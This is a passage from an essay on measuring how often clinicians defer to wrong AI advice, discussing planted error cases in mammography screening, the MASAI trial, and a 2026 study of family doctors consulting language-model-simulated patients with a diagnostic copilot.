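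Planted cases would take up little of a radiologist's time. At 50 examinations an hour, the reading speed that Lång and colleagues assume, one planted case an hour would take up 2% of it. A unit with 16 radiologists, as in the Swedish trial, could collect 384 decisions in 24 weeks if each radiologist saw one planted error a week. These would be enough to estimate the unit's own deference rate to within about five percentage points.

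Planting even one cancer per 100 examinations would more than double the number of cancers the radiologists see. Most of those in the Swedish trial read about 100 examinations a week, and screening there finds about six cancers in every 1,000. The radiologists might become more careful, which would be good for patients but would lower the measured rate of deference.

The hospital would also have to keep test cases out of real medical records and make sure nobody received a recall letter because of one. Staff should know that tests occur, though not which cases are tests. This might make them distrust the AI in general, so the hospital would also need to track how often they overrule correct advice. If low scores led to punishment, radiologists might recall more healthy women to protect themselves. It would be safer to use the results for training, at least until the hospital knew how well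 they reflected ordinary work.

How safely an organisation can plant faulty advice in a live system depends on whether it can stop a mistake before anyone acts on it. Software agents are a promising case because a company could insert a fake request to delete important files and program the system never to carry it out, whatever the user clicked. A child-welfare hotline is much less suitable. An invented call would take up time that a worker could have spent on a real child, and a convincing one could send an investigator to someone's home.

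### Simulated patients and hidden advice

Simulation avoids these dangers. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. Unlike a doctor reading a written case, they had to decide what to ask. A working AI assistant listened to every consultation and generated suggestions, but the doctor could see them in only some consultations.

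The assistant ran in every consultation, even when the doctor couldn't see its suggestion, so the researchers could measure how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the consultations where the doctor could see it and 38.8% of those where the doctor couldn't. The formula for deference gives about 28%, half the 55.8% match rate. This estimate is uncertain because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Doctors were also more likely to include the right diagnosis among their three answers with the assistant's help (74.6% compared with 62.3%).

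Cusacovich and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from looking anything up. They describe the study as a stress test that comes before trials in real clinics. Hospitals can get closer to ordinary practice by giving staff old cases in which a real system made a mistake. The images and errors would be genuine, but staff who knew the cases were old would also know that nobody's health was at stake.

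A hospital that didn't yet know whether an AI helped could also show doctors its advice for a random half of patients and store it unseen for the rest. Once the correct diagnoses were known, researchers could find the cases the AI got wrong and compare how often doctors made the same mistake with and without seeing its advice. This would measure the deference rate in live work, with a proper baseline and no planted errors. The wait would be long for diseases that take years to appear, and the method would stop being ethical once there was good evidence that patients did better with the AI or without it.

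The MASAI trial may already have much of the necessary data. The researchers didn't run the AI on the control group's mammograms during the trial, but they planned to store the trial's images so that they could reanalyse them with newer software. If they ran the original version on the control images, they could identify the cancers it would have scored low and compare how often radiologists found such cancers in each group. However, examinations with low scores had one reader in the AI group and two in the control group, so if radiologists with AI missed more of these cancers, the cause could be either the reassuring score or the missing second reader.
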